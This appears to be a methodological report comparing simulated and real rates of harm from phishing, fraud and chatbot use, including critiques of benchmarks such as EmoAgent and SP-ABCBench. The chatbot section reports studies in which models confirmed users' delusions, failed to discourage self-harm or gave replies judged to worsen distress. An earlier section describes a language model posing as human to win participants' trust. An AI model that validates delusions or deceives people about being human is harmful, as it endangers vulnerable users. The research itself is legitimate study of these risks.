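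A survey experiment on voice phishing had the same limitation on a larger scale. Each of 4,100 American adults heard or read one scam call and said whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure", and the figure reached 36.1% for a cloned voice that imitated a sister in distress. These percentages include people who were only unsure, so they would overstate actual compliance even if every answer were honest. The gap between scams is more useful because it suggests that an appeal from a relative is far more persuasive than a message about a bank card.

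In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues measured an action, but only after a week of conversation. They studied romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a close relationship with someone before steering them towards a fake investment. Twenty-two participants each chatted on WhatsApp with a person and a language model for seven days, believing that both were human. On the last day, both asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed when the model asked, compared with 18% when the person did.

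In a group of 22, those percentages are 10 people and 4 people. The partners also recommended different apps (the model a productivity tool, the human a puzzle game), which may explain some of the difference. The result suggests that a model can build enough trust to get a small favour. It can't show how many people a romance scammer would rob, because the researchers told participants to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and most strangers who receive a scammer's first message presumably never chat that much. Gressel and colleagues say their compliance rates reflect trust "rather than predicted financial loss".

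A field click rate is measured among everyone who was sent a message, including people on holiday. Stated intention is measured among people who have read the message and are answering a question about it, and compliance in the trust experiment among people who have already talked to the stranger for a week. A simulation could match one of these measures and still be far from the others. An LLM agent that receives an email in its prompt and must choose an action is in much the same position as the participants in Francia and colleagues' study, so matching their 36.9% would not show that the agent behaves like an employee with a full inbox.

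### From one message to a year

To turn a click rate per message into a yearly rate, a researcher also needs to know how many phishing messages people receive in a year. The earlier formula for the yearly harm rate still works if the chance of a click replaces the chance of a loss. At 4% per message, roughly the rate for generic emails in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the chance of at least one click in a year is 22% with 6 independent messages, 39% with 12 (1 − 0.96¹²), and 62% with 24. Field experiments don't measure how many messages people normally receive, because the employer decides how many tests to send.

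Records from Bethany and colleagues' university give a rough idea of how many phishing emails employees actually receive. In 90 days, its systems removed 40,944 phishing emails that had already reached mailboxes. If all of them had gone to the 9,129 employees in the experiment, the rate would be about 18 per employee per year. The true rate could be lower, because some of the emails may have gone to other people, or higher, because the count misses phishing emails that nobody identified. A rate of 12 a year is therefore plausible.

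The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. A given number of clicks therefore comes from fewer people than independence would predict.

How much this lowers the yearly share depends on why people click again. Clicking may change them, for example by teaching them that nothing bad happens. If only the result of the previous message affects whether someone clicks, the two probabilities imply a long-run click rate of 10.4%, and 69% of employees would click at least once in 12 messages. If clicks were independent at the same rate, 73% would, so the clustering makes little difference in this case.

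Alternatively, some employees may always be more susceptible than others. If their individual click probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) whose spread reproduces the same 20.04% and 9.25%, the share with at least one click in 12 messages falls further, to 56%. This is because someone who has ignored the first six messages is probably careful and will probably ignore the next six too.

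Hydari and colleagues conclude that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between employees. After adjusting for these differences in two ways, they estimate that a click raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points before adjustment. The lower estimate strongly supports their conclusion. With the higher estimate, the adjustments remove only about two-fifths of the 11.6 points, so the yearly share could be well above 56%.

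The same approach can be applied to the generic emails, though nobody has measured how strongly clicks cluster at a 4% rate. If differences between people are stable and one person's clicks are as correlated as in Hydari and colleagues' data, the share of people who click at least once in a year falls from 39% to about 27%. If clickers are instead about 2.2 times as likely as non-clickers to click on the next message, as in those data, the share falls to about 33%. A simulation whose agents are all nearly equally susceptible would not reproduce this reduction, even if it matched the click rate for a single message exactly.

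### Filters, losses and everyone else

Spam filters block many real phishing emails, but the test emails in these experiments get through. Czybik and colleagues put their sending server on the spam filter's list of approved senders, and Bethany and colleagues' messages also bypassed the filters. The filters at Bethany and colleagues' university missed only about 5% of known phishing attacks, so multiplying a field click rate by the number of phishing emails attackers send would greatly overestimate the clicks. The overestimate may be much smaller for new kinds of attack. When Czybik and colleagues exposed their emails to a university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949.

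Other features of the tests lower the measured rate. In Germany, employees received a notice about the exercise and links to training material a week before the first emails went out, and the university already ran regular phishing tests. Czybik and colleagues therefore regard their click rates as a lower bound for AI-written spear phishing. This is reasonable for emails that reach the inbox, but it doesn't account for those a filter would stop. Rozema and Davis excluded highly distressing stories, such as a family emergency, which real scammers can use.

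Nobody loses money in any of these experiments. Even a stolen password may be useless to an attacker if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone. Bethany and colleagues cite an investigation of real phishing campaigns by Oest and colleagues, in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the fake sites gave up their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. If that share applied to the 4% who click on a generic email, each message would lead to fraud for about 0.3% of recipients. With twelve independent messages a year, about 3.5% of people would suffer fraud, compared with the 39% who would click at least once. The calculation combines different populations and scams, so the 3.5% figure only illustrates how much rarer losses can be than clicks.

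The four large experiments also cover only employees, tested through their work email. Three took place at universities and one at a financial company, all with security teams and training programmes. Susceptibility varied even within these workplaces. At Bethany and colleagues' university, 14.1% of people in student jobs clicked, compared with 11.6% of faculty and researchers. Work-email tests cannot measure how often retired people pay after getting a scam text on a private phone, with no security team to remove it and no colleague to report it first.

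## What fraud victimization surveys measure

Fraud victimization surveys reach many of the people whom workplace phishing tests miss. Each survey asks a sample of a country's adults whether they lost money to fraud, usually in the past twelve months, and researchers use the answers to estimate the share of all adults who did. That share is a harm rate that could be compared with the fraud rate of a simulated population, but survey estimates for American adults range from about 1% to 50%.

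### From answers to a rate

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) ran its first national survey of personal fraud in late 2017. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) describes how interviewers added fraud questions to the end of the National Crime Victimization Survey, a regular survey of American households. They first asked about seven types of fraud, including fake charities, fake debts and romance scams. For example, they asked whether the person had paid for a product or service that never arrived or turned out to be a scam. They then asked those who said yes whether the seller had returned all the money without a formal claim or legal action, and BJS counted only those who said no as victims.

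The questions covered the twelve months before the interview, so someone interviewed in October 2017 answered for October 2016 to September 2017. A person who lost money three times in that period counts once.

Survey researchers then weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. If young men make up 10% of adults but only 5% of respondents, each young man who answered counts double. The rate is

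prevalence = total weight of the victims ÷ total weight of all respondents

Weighting corrects the sizes of the groups but not differences within them. If the young men who agree to an interview are more careful with money than those who refuse, the estimate will still be too low.

About 51,200 people completed the BJS questions. From their answers, BJS estimated that 1.25% of adults, or 3.0 million people, had been victims of fraud, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.13% to 1.36%. This narrow interval accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for misunderstood questions, forgotten losses or victims who kept quiet.

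### One country, three rates

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also surveyed Americans about fraud in 2017. It found that almost 16% of consumers had been victims in the past year, according to *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (Houtti, Roy and colleagues, 2024). This is about thirteen times the BJS rate for the same year.

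A third survey produced a much higher rate than the other two. For *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud* (2017), DeLiema, Mottola and Deevy surveyed about 2,000 American adults online in spring 2016, with funding from the FINRA Foundation, an investor education charity. Half of the respondents (50.3%) reported at least one type of fraud in the past year.

The pilot was a trial run for the BJS survey. BJS staff advised on its design, and both surveys covered the same seven types of fraud with almost the same definition, yet their rates differ by a factor of forty. The gap is wider for some types. For scams in which someone poses as a relative, friend or lover, the pilot's rate was 11.3%, nearly 190 times the BJS rate of 0.06%.

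### Why the rates differ

BJS had expected a rate of about 12%, so it commissioned a review of its survey. The review, *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023), compared the result with 14 other sources, whose rates ranged from below 0.1% to 21%. The reviewers finished the work in 2019, before they could use the FTC's 2017 results, so they used the FTC's 2011 survey, which had found a rate of 10.8%.

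| | BJS, 2017 | FTC, 2011 | FINRA Foundation pilot, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 1.25% | 10.8% | 50.3% |
| Respondents | 51,200 | 3,638 | 1,996 |
| Sample | Random households | Random phone numbers | Volunteers from an online panel |
| Interview | In person or by phone, after questions on crime | By phone | Online, with no interviewer |

Part of the gap comes from what each survey counts as fraud. For a bad business opportunity, BJS asked whether someone had tricked or lied to the buyer and whether the buyer had failed to get all their money back. The FTC asked whether the buyer had made less than half of what they had been led to expect. Someone who bought a franchise from an honest seller and earned very little in the first year could count as a victim in the FTC survey but not in the BJS one.

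The FTC also counted unauthorised billing, where a company charges people for something they never agreed to buy, but this explains little of the gap. Langton and colleagues put unauthorised billing and other unclassified frauds at 3.6 million of the FTC's 25.6 million victims. Removing all of them would leave at least 22 million victims, or about 9% of adults.

The definition of loss can matter far more. In a 2013 survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, 2.1% of respondents had lost money to fraud. The rate rises to 6.8% if it includes people who responded to a fraudulent offer without losing money, and to 67% if it includes everyone who received one. But BJS and the FTC both asked about money that people had paid, so counting attempts can't explain most of the difference between them. BJS also calculated its rate under five definitions of varying strictness, and the results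 ranged only from 0.78% to 1.60%.

Mistaken answers are a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Before the BJS survey, researchers tested the questions in about 340 interviews and asked people to describe what had happened to them. Many had reported fraud because an ordinary investment had lost money, or because a relative had spent a loan on something other than what it was for. Some had reported it because their fast food didn't look like the picture. The researchers rewrote the questions until fewer people made such mistakes.

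The pilot came before those changes, and DeLiema and colleagues acknowledge that it recorded poor service and shoddy goods as well as fraud. Only 19.8% of the sample believed that someone had intentionally defrauded them. DeLiema and colleagues describe this group as 52% of the victims, so victims must have made up about 38% of the sample. The 50.3% therefore seems to include many people whom the follow-up questions on losses ruled out.

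Mistakes like these have a large effect because most people are not victims. If p is the true rate, a is the share of victims who admit it, and f is the share of other people who wrongly say yes, then

measured rate = p × a + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 2% of adults are fraud victims, half of them say so in a survey, and 5% of non-victims mistakenly say they were victims. The survey's estimate would be 5.9%, and most of the people counted would not be victims. Without the mistaken answers, the estimate would be 1%.

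### Who answers, and what they remember

People who take part may also differ from those who don't. Of the adults BJS could have asked about fraud, 77.3% answered, but the response rate falls to 57.6% once refusals at earlier stages are included. Morgan reports that a check found no evidence that nonresponse had biased the estimate. For the true rate to be 16%, about 36% of the people who didn't take part would have to be victims, which is hard to believe.

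The FTC's 2011 survey is more exposed to this problem because only about 15% of the people it tried to reach took part. If none of the others had been victims, the rate would fall from 10.8% to 1.6%. That assumption is extreme, but victims may well be more willing than others to answer a survey about fraud. The pilot's sample is even harder to assess because, although its volunteers matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and region, nobody knows how people who join survey panels differ from others in their experience of fraud. About a third of those who started the questionnaire also dropped out.

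Memory errors can raise or lower the measured rate. *The Scope of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) describes early tests in which researchers surveyed crime victims identified from police files. Recall was best for crimes in the previous three months, so a survey that covers a year probably misses some small losses. People also tend to remember upsetting events as more recent than they were, which adds older frauds to the count. Surveys that interview the same people repeatedly can reduce this error by excluding incidents reported in the previous interview. BJS did not make this correction to its fraud figures.

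Some victims remember the fraud but don't want to talk about it. BJS avoided the word "fraud" in its screening questions, but it asked them at the end of an interview about crime. DeLiema and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which presenting a survey as a crime survey made people report less fraud, especially women and people aged 65 or over. The same effect could have lowered the BJS rate.

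A few studies have surveyed people known to be fraud victims, and Houtti and colleagues report that only about half admitted being defrauded. If the same were true of the BJS survey, and nobody had mistakenly reported fraud, the true rate would be 2.5%. For underreporting alone to explain the gap with the FTC's 16%, only about one victim in thirteen could have admitted it in the BJS survey.

Langton and colleagues do not rank these causes, because the surveys differ in too many ways at once. They also leave open whether BJS measured fraud better than earlier surveys or missed many of the victims. The calculations above suggest that missed victims can't explain the whole gap, and that mistaken or overly broad answers probably account for a good part of the higher rates.

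### More recent surveys

In a newer survey of 8,369 people in 12 countries, Houtti and colleagues found that, averaged across countries, 15% of internet users said they had lost money to a scam in the past year. The rate ranged from 7% in South Korea to 25% in South Africa, and was generally higher in poorer countries. A simulation meant to represent people in general therefore has no single rate to match. Houtti and colleagues asked one broad question and let respondents decide what counted as a scam, so some of the variation between countries may come from different ideas of what a scam is.

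In *A Pervasive Threat*, Bera (2025) analysed a survey of 3,812 US adults for the Aspen Institute. In the survey, 33% reported a fraud or scam in the previous year. Bera puts the total loss after refunds at $42.7 billion or more, and the average loss at nearly $2,400. If that average covers everyone who lost money after refunds, dividing the total by the average gives about 18 million people, or roughly 7% of adults. So the 33% probably includes many people who ended up losing no money.

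The 33% also combines two kinds of event, because the survey asked about them together. Bera separates scams, in which criminals deceive people into making a payment themselves, from fraud in the banking sense, in which money leaves an account without the owner's consent. A person whose card number is stolen may never have had a decision to make, which would leave a language model playing that person with no decision to simulate. A simulation of persuasion should therefore be compared only with scams.

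The Crime Survey for England and Wales has the same problem. Langton and colleagues calculated that its 2017 fraud rate fell from 6.4% to 1.5% once they removed the cases that BJS would call identity theft. For the year to March 2025, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated 4.2 million incidents of fraud, 31% more than a year earlier. About 3 million involved a loss. Victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those, but not in the other 0.9 million or so, around a fifth of all fraud incidents. These ONS figures count incidents, not people. In its bulletin for the year to June 2026, the ONS still lists fraud as an exception to the general fall in crime over ten years.

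### Comparing a simulation with a survey

In Ren and colleagues' fraud benchmark, between 1% and 41% of simulated users lost money, depending on the models and settings. The surveys cover most of that range, so a survey rate that matches a simulated one is easy to find. The benchmark's 1% result is close to the BJS rate, its 11% result is close to the FTC's 10.8% for 2011, and its 15% result equals the average across the 12 countries.

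Such a match means little. Langton and colleagues' comparison covers ten surveys, including BJS's own, and the FTC's 2017 figure, the pilot, the 12-country average and Bera's 33% add four more estimates. By a rough calculation, a number picked at random between 1% and 41% would fall within two percentage points of at least one of these estimates about 63% of the time. A researcher who chose the survey after seeing the simulated rate could therefore expect to find agreement even if the simulation were useless.

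The comparison means something only if both rates describe the same thing. At least five features have to agree:

| Feature | BJS survey | Ren and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Type of fraud | Seven types, with products and services affecting 65% of victims | 28 types, with equal numbers of posts |
| Period | Twelve months | Steps with no fixed length |
| Exposure | Whatever people met in ordinary life | One account in eleven belongs to a fraudster |
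| Loss | Money paid and not fully returned | Any successful fraud, whatever the amount |
| Age | 18 and over | 18 to 65, in equal proportions |

Researchers could easily fix some of these mismatches by copying the survey's mix of frauds, letting simulated sellers give refunds, and drawing ages from a census. The effect of the age limit depends on which survey they use. In the BJS data, the National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024) found rates of 1.33% for people aged 60 or over and 1.21% for younger adults, a difference that chance could explain. In the pilot, victims were on average nine years younger than other respondents, so leaving out older people would raise the rate.

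Period and exposure are harder to match because most fraud surveys don't count how many scam messages people receive. One way around this is to compare losses only among people who received a fraudulent offer. In the AARP survey, 2.1% of respondents lost money and 67% had received an offer, so about 3% of those who received one lost money. A simulation in which every agent receives an offer could be compared with that 3% if the agents receive a similar number of offers over the year. People forget scams they ignored, so the true share is probably lower than 3%.

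The surveys agree more on which types of fraud are most common than on their rates. Products and services fraud came first in the BJS survey, the FTC's 2011 survey and the pilot, even though their overall rates differed enormously. It ranks first partly because the category is very broad. A simulation could reasonably be expected to reproduce that first place, but the surveys provide no agreed ranking for the other types. Investment fraud, for example, was second in the pilot and last in the BJS survey.

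### Does a poor benchmark excuse a poor simulation?

Surveys disagree by a factor of forty, so they can't rule out a simulated rate of 11% under every reasonable definition of fraud. It would also be unfair to require a simulation to match any of them to the nearest percentage point. But the disagreement between surveys is no reason to believe the 11% figure, since it could equally be used to defend a simulated rate of 3% or 30%.

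Some of the disagreement between surveys comes from differences in what they measure. The 2.1%, 6.8% and 67% in the AARP survey are answers to three different questions, and all three could be correct. Once researchers decide which question matters, they can set aside many of the competing figures.

Researchers can also put limits on the remaining error. If only half of the victims in the BJS survey disclosed the fraud, and nonparticipants were twice as likely as participants to be victims, the estimated rate would rise from 1.25% to about 3.6%. Someone who thinks the true rate is 16% would need to explain which of these assumptions is wrong and by how much.

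Complaint records provide another, imperfect check on the survey. The BJS answers imply that about 58,000 fraud victims complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2017, but the centre recorded about 231,000 comparable complaints, which suggests that the survey missed many victims. The FTC's complaint database gives the opposite result when reports without a loss are excluded. It had 1.14 million fraud reports, but only 21% of all reports in the database involved a loss, which would leave about 240,000, far fewer than the 619,000 the survey implies. Complaint records also include repeat reports from the same person and omit some complaints made to the police. They can't establish the true rate, but they can reveal errors that would be hard to detect from the survey alone.

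Langton and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which researchers randomly assign members of a representative sample to different versions of the questions. Any difference between the groups would then come from the wording. They say their own comparison can't validate the BJS rate without such experiments.

Simulations allow similar experiments at much lower cost. But when Ren and colleagues swapped the model that played the users, the result couldn't show which model behaves more like people. Survey respondents, by contrast, belong to the population of interest, and each either lost money or didn't. Researchers can ask them what they meant by an answer or, with permission, check it against their bank records. They can't check a simulated user's answers this way, because the simulation would have invented any bank records too.

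Uncertainty in the surveys also makes simulations harder to trust, because a simulation tuned to match a survey reproduces the survey's errors. Researchers could tune the same simulated town so that its residents lose money to fraud at the BJS rate or at a rate thirteen times higher, and nothing inside the simulation would show which rate was right.

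## Simulated and observed distress among chatbot users

A decline in someone's mental health after talking to a chatbot is harder to document than money lost to fraud, which usually leaves a bank record. An experiment that might cause such a decline is also as hard to justify as a real scam. Several teams have therefore simulated vulnerable users, and some of their published rates exceed 30%. Companies that run chatbots find signs of serious distress in well under 1% of their users or conversations. The two sets of figures are shares of very different things, so they don't contradict each other.

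### Where EmoAgent's 34% comes from

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested four popular characters on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented personalities. The characters were a demon, the Joker, a sadistic villain and a domineering chief executive. They tested each one in two of the platform's conversation styles, "Meow" (quick and witty) and "Roar" (fast, with more strategic reasoning).

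GPT-4o simulated the users. Its personas came from Patient-Ψ, a system that simulates patients so that therapists can practise. Each persona includes a chart from cognitive behavioural therapy that links a patient's history and core beliefs to how they think, feel and act. Three of the simulated patients had depression, three had delusions and three had psychosis.

Every patient had eight conversations with each character in each style. Each conversation lasted ten rounds and began with a topic suited to the patient's condition. After the third round, another model could change the topic, and its task included steering the character towards ethically sensitive subjects. The patient filled in a clinical questionnaire before and after each conversation, with the chat history available the second time. A rise of even one point in the score counted as a deterioration.

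| Simulated condition | Score rose, Meow style | Score rose, Roar style |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusion | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Qiu and colleagues report deterioration in "more than 34.4%" of simulations. This is the lowest of these six rates and represents 33 of 96 conversations. The score rose in 59% of all 576 conversations. Neither percentage is a share of users, because the conversations all drew on the same nine patients.

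Many of the rises were small. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, runs from 0 to 27, and clinical researchers treat a rise of five points as meaningful. In the Roar style, 44.8% of conversations produced some rise, but only ten conversations (10.4%) produced one that large. Seven of the ten were with the chief executive character, making up 29.2% of his conversations in that style. Yet when Qiu and colleagues later tested a protective system on the same character and style, the rate without protection was 9.4%.

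The PHQ-9 also covers symptoms over the past two weeks, so a real patient's score shouldn't change much if they complete it before and after a conversation on the same afternoon. A simulated patient hasn't lived through those two weeks and has only a persona and the transcript of an unpleasant chat to draw on, so its second score may partly reflect how gloomy the transcript was.

Delusion scores rose after more than nine in ten conversations in both styles, so the procedure itself may raise scores. A comparison with harmless conversations would help separate the procedure's effect from the characters' influence, but the main results don't include one.

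### Later simulations judge the chatbot's replies

More recent studies mostly assess what the chatbot writes rather than how the simulated user feels afterwards. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used 2,160 scenarios built from 18 reported cases of severe harm, including suicide, psychosis and violence. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages in advance, with symptoms that worsened in stages, and four models replied. A fifth model judged that 37.0% of the replies made further harm more likely.

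The simulated users' messages were written in advance, so the users got worse even when the chatbots' replies were excellent. The 37.0% is therefore a share of replies and can't show how many people would deteriorate. It also depends on which chatbots the researchers included. On average across the types of harm, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 25.8% for Sao10K Euryale, a model people use for role-play and companionship.

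*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison that EmoAgent lacked. A language model played two versions of each of 30 personas, one with a delusion and one with similar distress but no delusion. When the simulated user was delusional, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the false belief in fewer than 5% of turns, while four open-weight models did so in 41% to 61%. Without the delusion, all six models stayed below 6%. This is good evidence that delusional messages change how some chatbots reply. Because the models differed so much, no single rate of confirming delusions applies to chatbots in general.

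All these results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to review 90 simulated conversations, most of them with users at some risk of suicide. On a five-point scale of realism, the clinicians gave the users' presentation an average of 3.4 and their way of communicating 2.9. The level of suicide risk they perceived matched the intended level in 71.6% of ratings, and in most of the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than intended.

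How openly the simulated users disclosed their distress matched the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings, about as often as random guessing among the three levels would. Risk is hardest to detect in people who only hint at it, so a simulation with too many open users could make a chatbot look safer than it is.

Newer simulators may improve on this. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 516 published psychotherapy cases to model how a patient's thoughts, emotions and behaviour affect one another. Given the same short description several times, it produced more varied patients than Patient-Ψ. Mental-health professionals and trainees who interviewed its patients rated their authenticity at 4.6 out of 5. But more varied patients don't necessarily reflect how real patients vary, and the researchers say that safety estimates from their 42 simulated users still depend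 on the simulator's clinical validity. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which bases its simulated users on Reddit histories, similarly describes its conversations as controlled stress tests, not as reproductions of how real users' illnesses develop.

Researchers can also test models on real users' messages instead of simulated ones. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had current models write new replies to the real messages in 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. In the original logs, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. Moore and colleagues expected this drop because they had selected harmful conversations. A rate from conversations selected for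 harm can be far too high even when the people and their messages are real.

But short tests can underestimate risk. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. EmoAgent's ten rounds may therefore miss some of the risk to people who talk to a chatbot for months.

### What the human data count

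The best-known figures for real users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often signs of distress appear in ChatGPT conversations.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
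| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2025, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people appear in more than one row. The yearly share would be less than 52 times the weekly share because, as with repeat clicks on phishing emails, some people would be counted in more than one week.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because false alarms can greatly inflate counts of rare signs of distress, as mistaken answers can in fraud surveys. If 700 of a million users really show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would add about 1,000 false alarms, more than doubling the count.

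Even a perfect detector of symptoms wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused them. Some users were ill before they started using it, and someone in a manic episode may write to a chatbot more than usual. Symptoms that first appear after a person starts using ChatGPT might also have appeared without it.

In a newer study of usage, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, counting conversations instead of people. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The study mainly measured potential because researchers can rarely tell from a chat log what the user went on to believe or do. Converting these figures into a share of users would require knowing how many conversations vulnerable people have.

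A randomised trial can provide better evidence of cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, not clinical symptoms such as depression or psychosis.

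On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused these changes. People who used it more each day ended lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. The difference in loneliness was also small, at about 0.03 points on a four-point scale for each standard deviation of extra daily use.

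The trial doesn't refute EmoAgent's rate, because a few people can get much worse without changing the average much. If ten of the 981 participants had each become lonelier by a full point, the average would have risen by only 0.01 points.

### From a conditional rate to a population rate

EmoAgent's 34.4% is a conditional rate that applies only when a user who is already ill has a particular kind of conversation with a particular character. OpenAI also publishes conditional rates. In its tests with difficult mental-health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 fell short of the desired behaviour 73% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

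To turn a conditional rate into a share of all users, a researcher needs two more numbers:

H = v × e × c

Here v is the share of users who are vulnerable, e is the share of vulnerable users who have the risky kind of conversation during the period, and c is the share of that last group who are harmed. In an invented example, 1% of users are vulnerable, 5% of them have such conversations, and 30% of those are harmed. Multiplying the three gives 0.015% of all users, or 150 in a million, so the conditional rate c is 2,000 times the overall rate.

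The estimate of H is only as reliable as its least reliable input. If v could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and e anywhere from 1% to 20%, H would range from 0.0015% to 0.12% even if the simulated 30% were exactly right. OpenAI's 0.07% falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the match is little evidence that the estimate is accurate, as was also true for fraud.

The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the vulnerable group, which a simulation of only vulnerable patients can't detect. If 0.1% of the other 99% of users were harmed, they would make up about 0.1% of all users, more than six times the 0.015%.

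Not everyone who deteriorates after a conversation is harmed by it. If 30% deteriorate but 25% would have done so anyway, the chatbot accounts for only 5 percentage points, and the population rate of harm falls to 0.0025%.

A simulation can help estimate only one of the three factors, c. Estimates of v have to come from health surveys or clinical records, and estimates of e from records of real use. Usage data such as those from OpenAI and from Sharma and colleagues mix v and e, because a company can recognise vulnerable people only if they reveal their condition in a chat.

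Simulations can only partly estimate even c, which depends on how the chatbot replies and how the person reacts. The chatbot in these tests is often the same model that real people use, so researchers can observe its replies directly and repeat the test whenever the model changes. But the person's reactions come from a language model playing a patient, and such personas tend to reproduce rare behaviour inaccurately.

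A simulation can still help to compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose harmful replies occur in 60% of risky conversations and half of the people who receive them deteriorate because of them, so that c is 30%, as in the example. If an update cuts harmful replies to 5% of conversations, c falls to 2.5%. This twelvefold reduction doesn't depend on v, e or the share of recipients who deteriorate because of harmful replies, as long as the update leaves all three unchanged, but the number of people it would protect does.

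## How closely simulated people match human data on security and misinformation

The most direct way to test whether simulated people react like real ones is to run the same study on both. Researchers have done this for privacy decisions and belief in false claims, which are easier to study than fraud or mental illness and involve some of the same judgements about whom to trust.

### Thirty tests from human studies

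Li and colleagues base their doubts about simulating security decisions on SP-ABCBench, their benchmark of 30 tests based on 15 published studies of people. Four tests cover attitudes, such as how worried people say they are about data collection. Eleven cover behaviour, such as whether people admit to shoplifting in an online questionnaire. The other fifteen cover coherence, meaning whether traits go together as they do in real people. For example, older adults tend to score higher on a scale of security attitudes. None of the behaviour tests involves a scam, so even a perfect score would not show how the agents respond to one.

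In each test, a language model plays as many participants as the original study had, with a similar mix of people. Li and colleagues wrote the personas in four ways:

- Demographic personas give only sex, age, education and income.
- Raw personas add a short biography, which a language model writes.
- Security-primed personas add the person's general attitudes and habits in security and privacy.
- Scenario-primed personas add how the person tends to behave in the kind of situation that the test covers.

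With demographic personas, the twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100 across the 30 tests. Across all models and persona styles, scores averaged 65.9 for attitudes, 59.2 for coherence and 56.1 for behaviour. Most of the studies are well known, so many of the results were probably in the models' training data, which should have raised their scores.

Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 59.1 with medium reasoning and 60.0 with minimal. The GPT-5 family averaged only about three points more than the older GPT-4.1 family. All twelve models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for current models.

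The models' ranking also depended on the type of persona. GPT-4.1-Mini came second with demographic personas and last with scenario-primed ones. A researcher therefore can't choose a model by its general ability, or even by its score with a different type of persona.

The policy-link test shows how much the persona style can matter. An agent reaches a website's sign-up page and gives either real details or fake or partial ones. In the original study, people disclosed more when the page had a visible link to a privacy policy. With security-primed personas, 99 or 100 of every 100 agents gave fake details whether or not the link was there, so the effect disappeared. With scenario-primed personas, all 100 gave fake details without the link, but only 21 did with it.

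Li and colleagues write that the second result closely matches the published effect, but they don't give the human rates. The simulation reproduces the direction of the effect. Its rates are harder to believe, because no agent gave real details on the page without a link. The agents also had no option to leave the page, which many real visitors would probably take.

Scenario-primed personas also pose a problem for estimating rates, because the model that writes them specifies in advance how each person tends to behave in that situation. The share of trusting people in the simulated population then depends on what the model wrote and isn't based on any survey of real people.

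### What the behaviour score leaves out

The behaviour score depends on a ratio, r. This is usually the rate of a behaviour in the condition where the original study found more of it, divided by the rate in the other condition. The formula is

score = 50 × r, if r is 1 or less

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) ÷ ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100

and any ratio above 100 scores 100. Suppose that in a human study, 7% of people disclosed a secret in one condition and 5% in the other. Four invented simulations of this study would score as follows:

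| Simulated rates | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7% and 5%, exactly as in the human study | 1.4 | 54 |
| 70% and 50% | 1.4 | 54 |
| 5% and 5% | 1 | 50 |
| 50% and 1% | 50 | 92 |

The perfect simulation gets the same score as one whose rates are ten times too high, and only four points more than one with no effect. The most exaggerated simulation scores highest by far. According to Li and colleagues' appendix, a ratio closer to the published one indicates better alignment in several tests, but the formula doesn't include the published ratio. A high behaviour score therefore isn't evidence that a simulation gets the rates right, or even the size of an effect.

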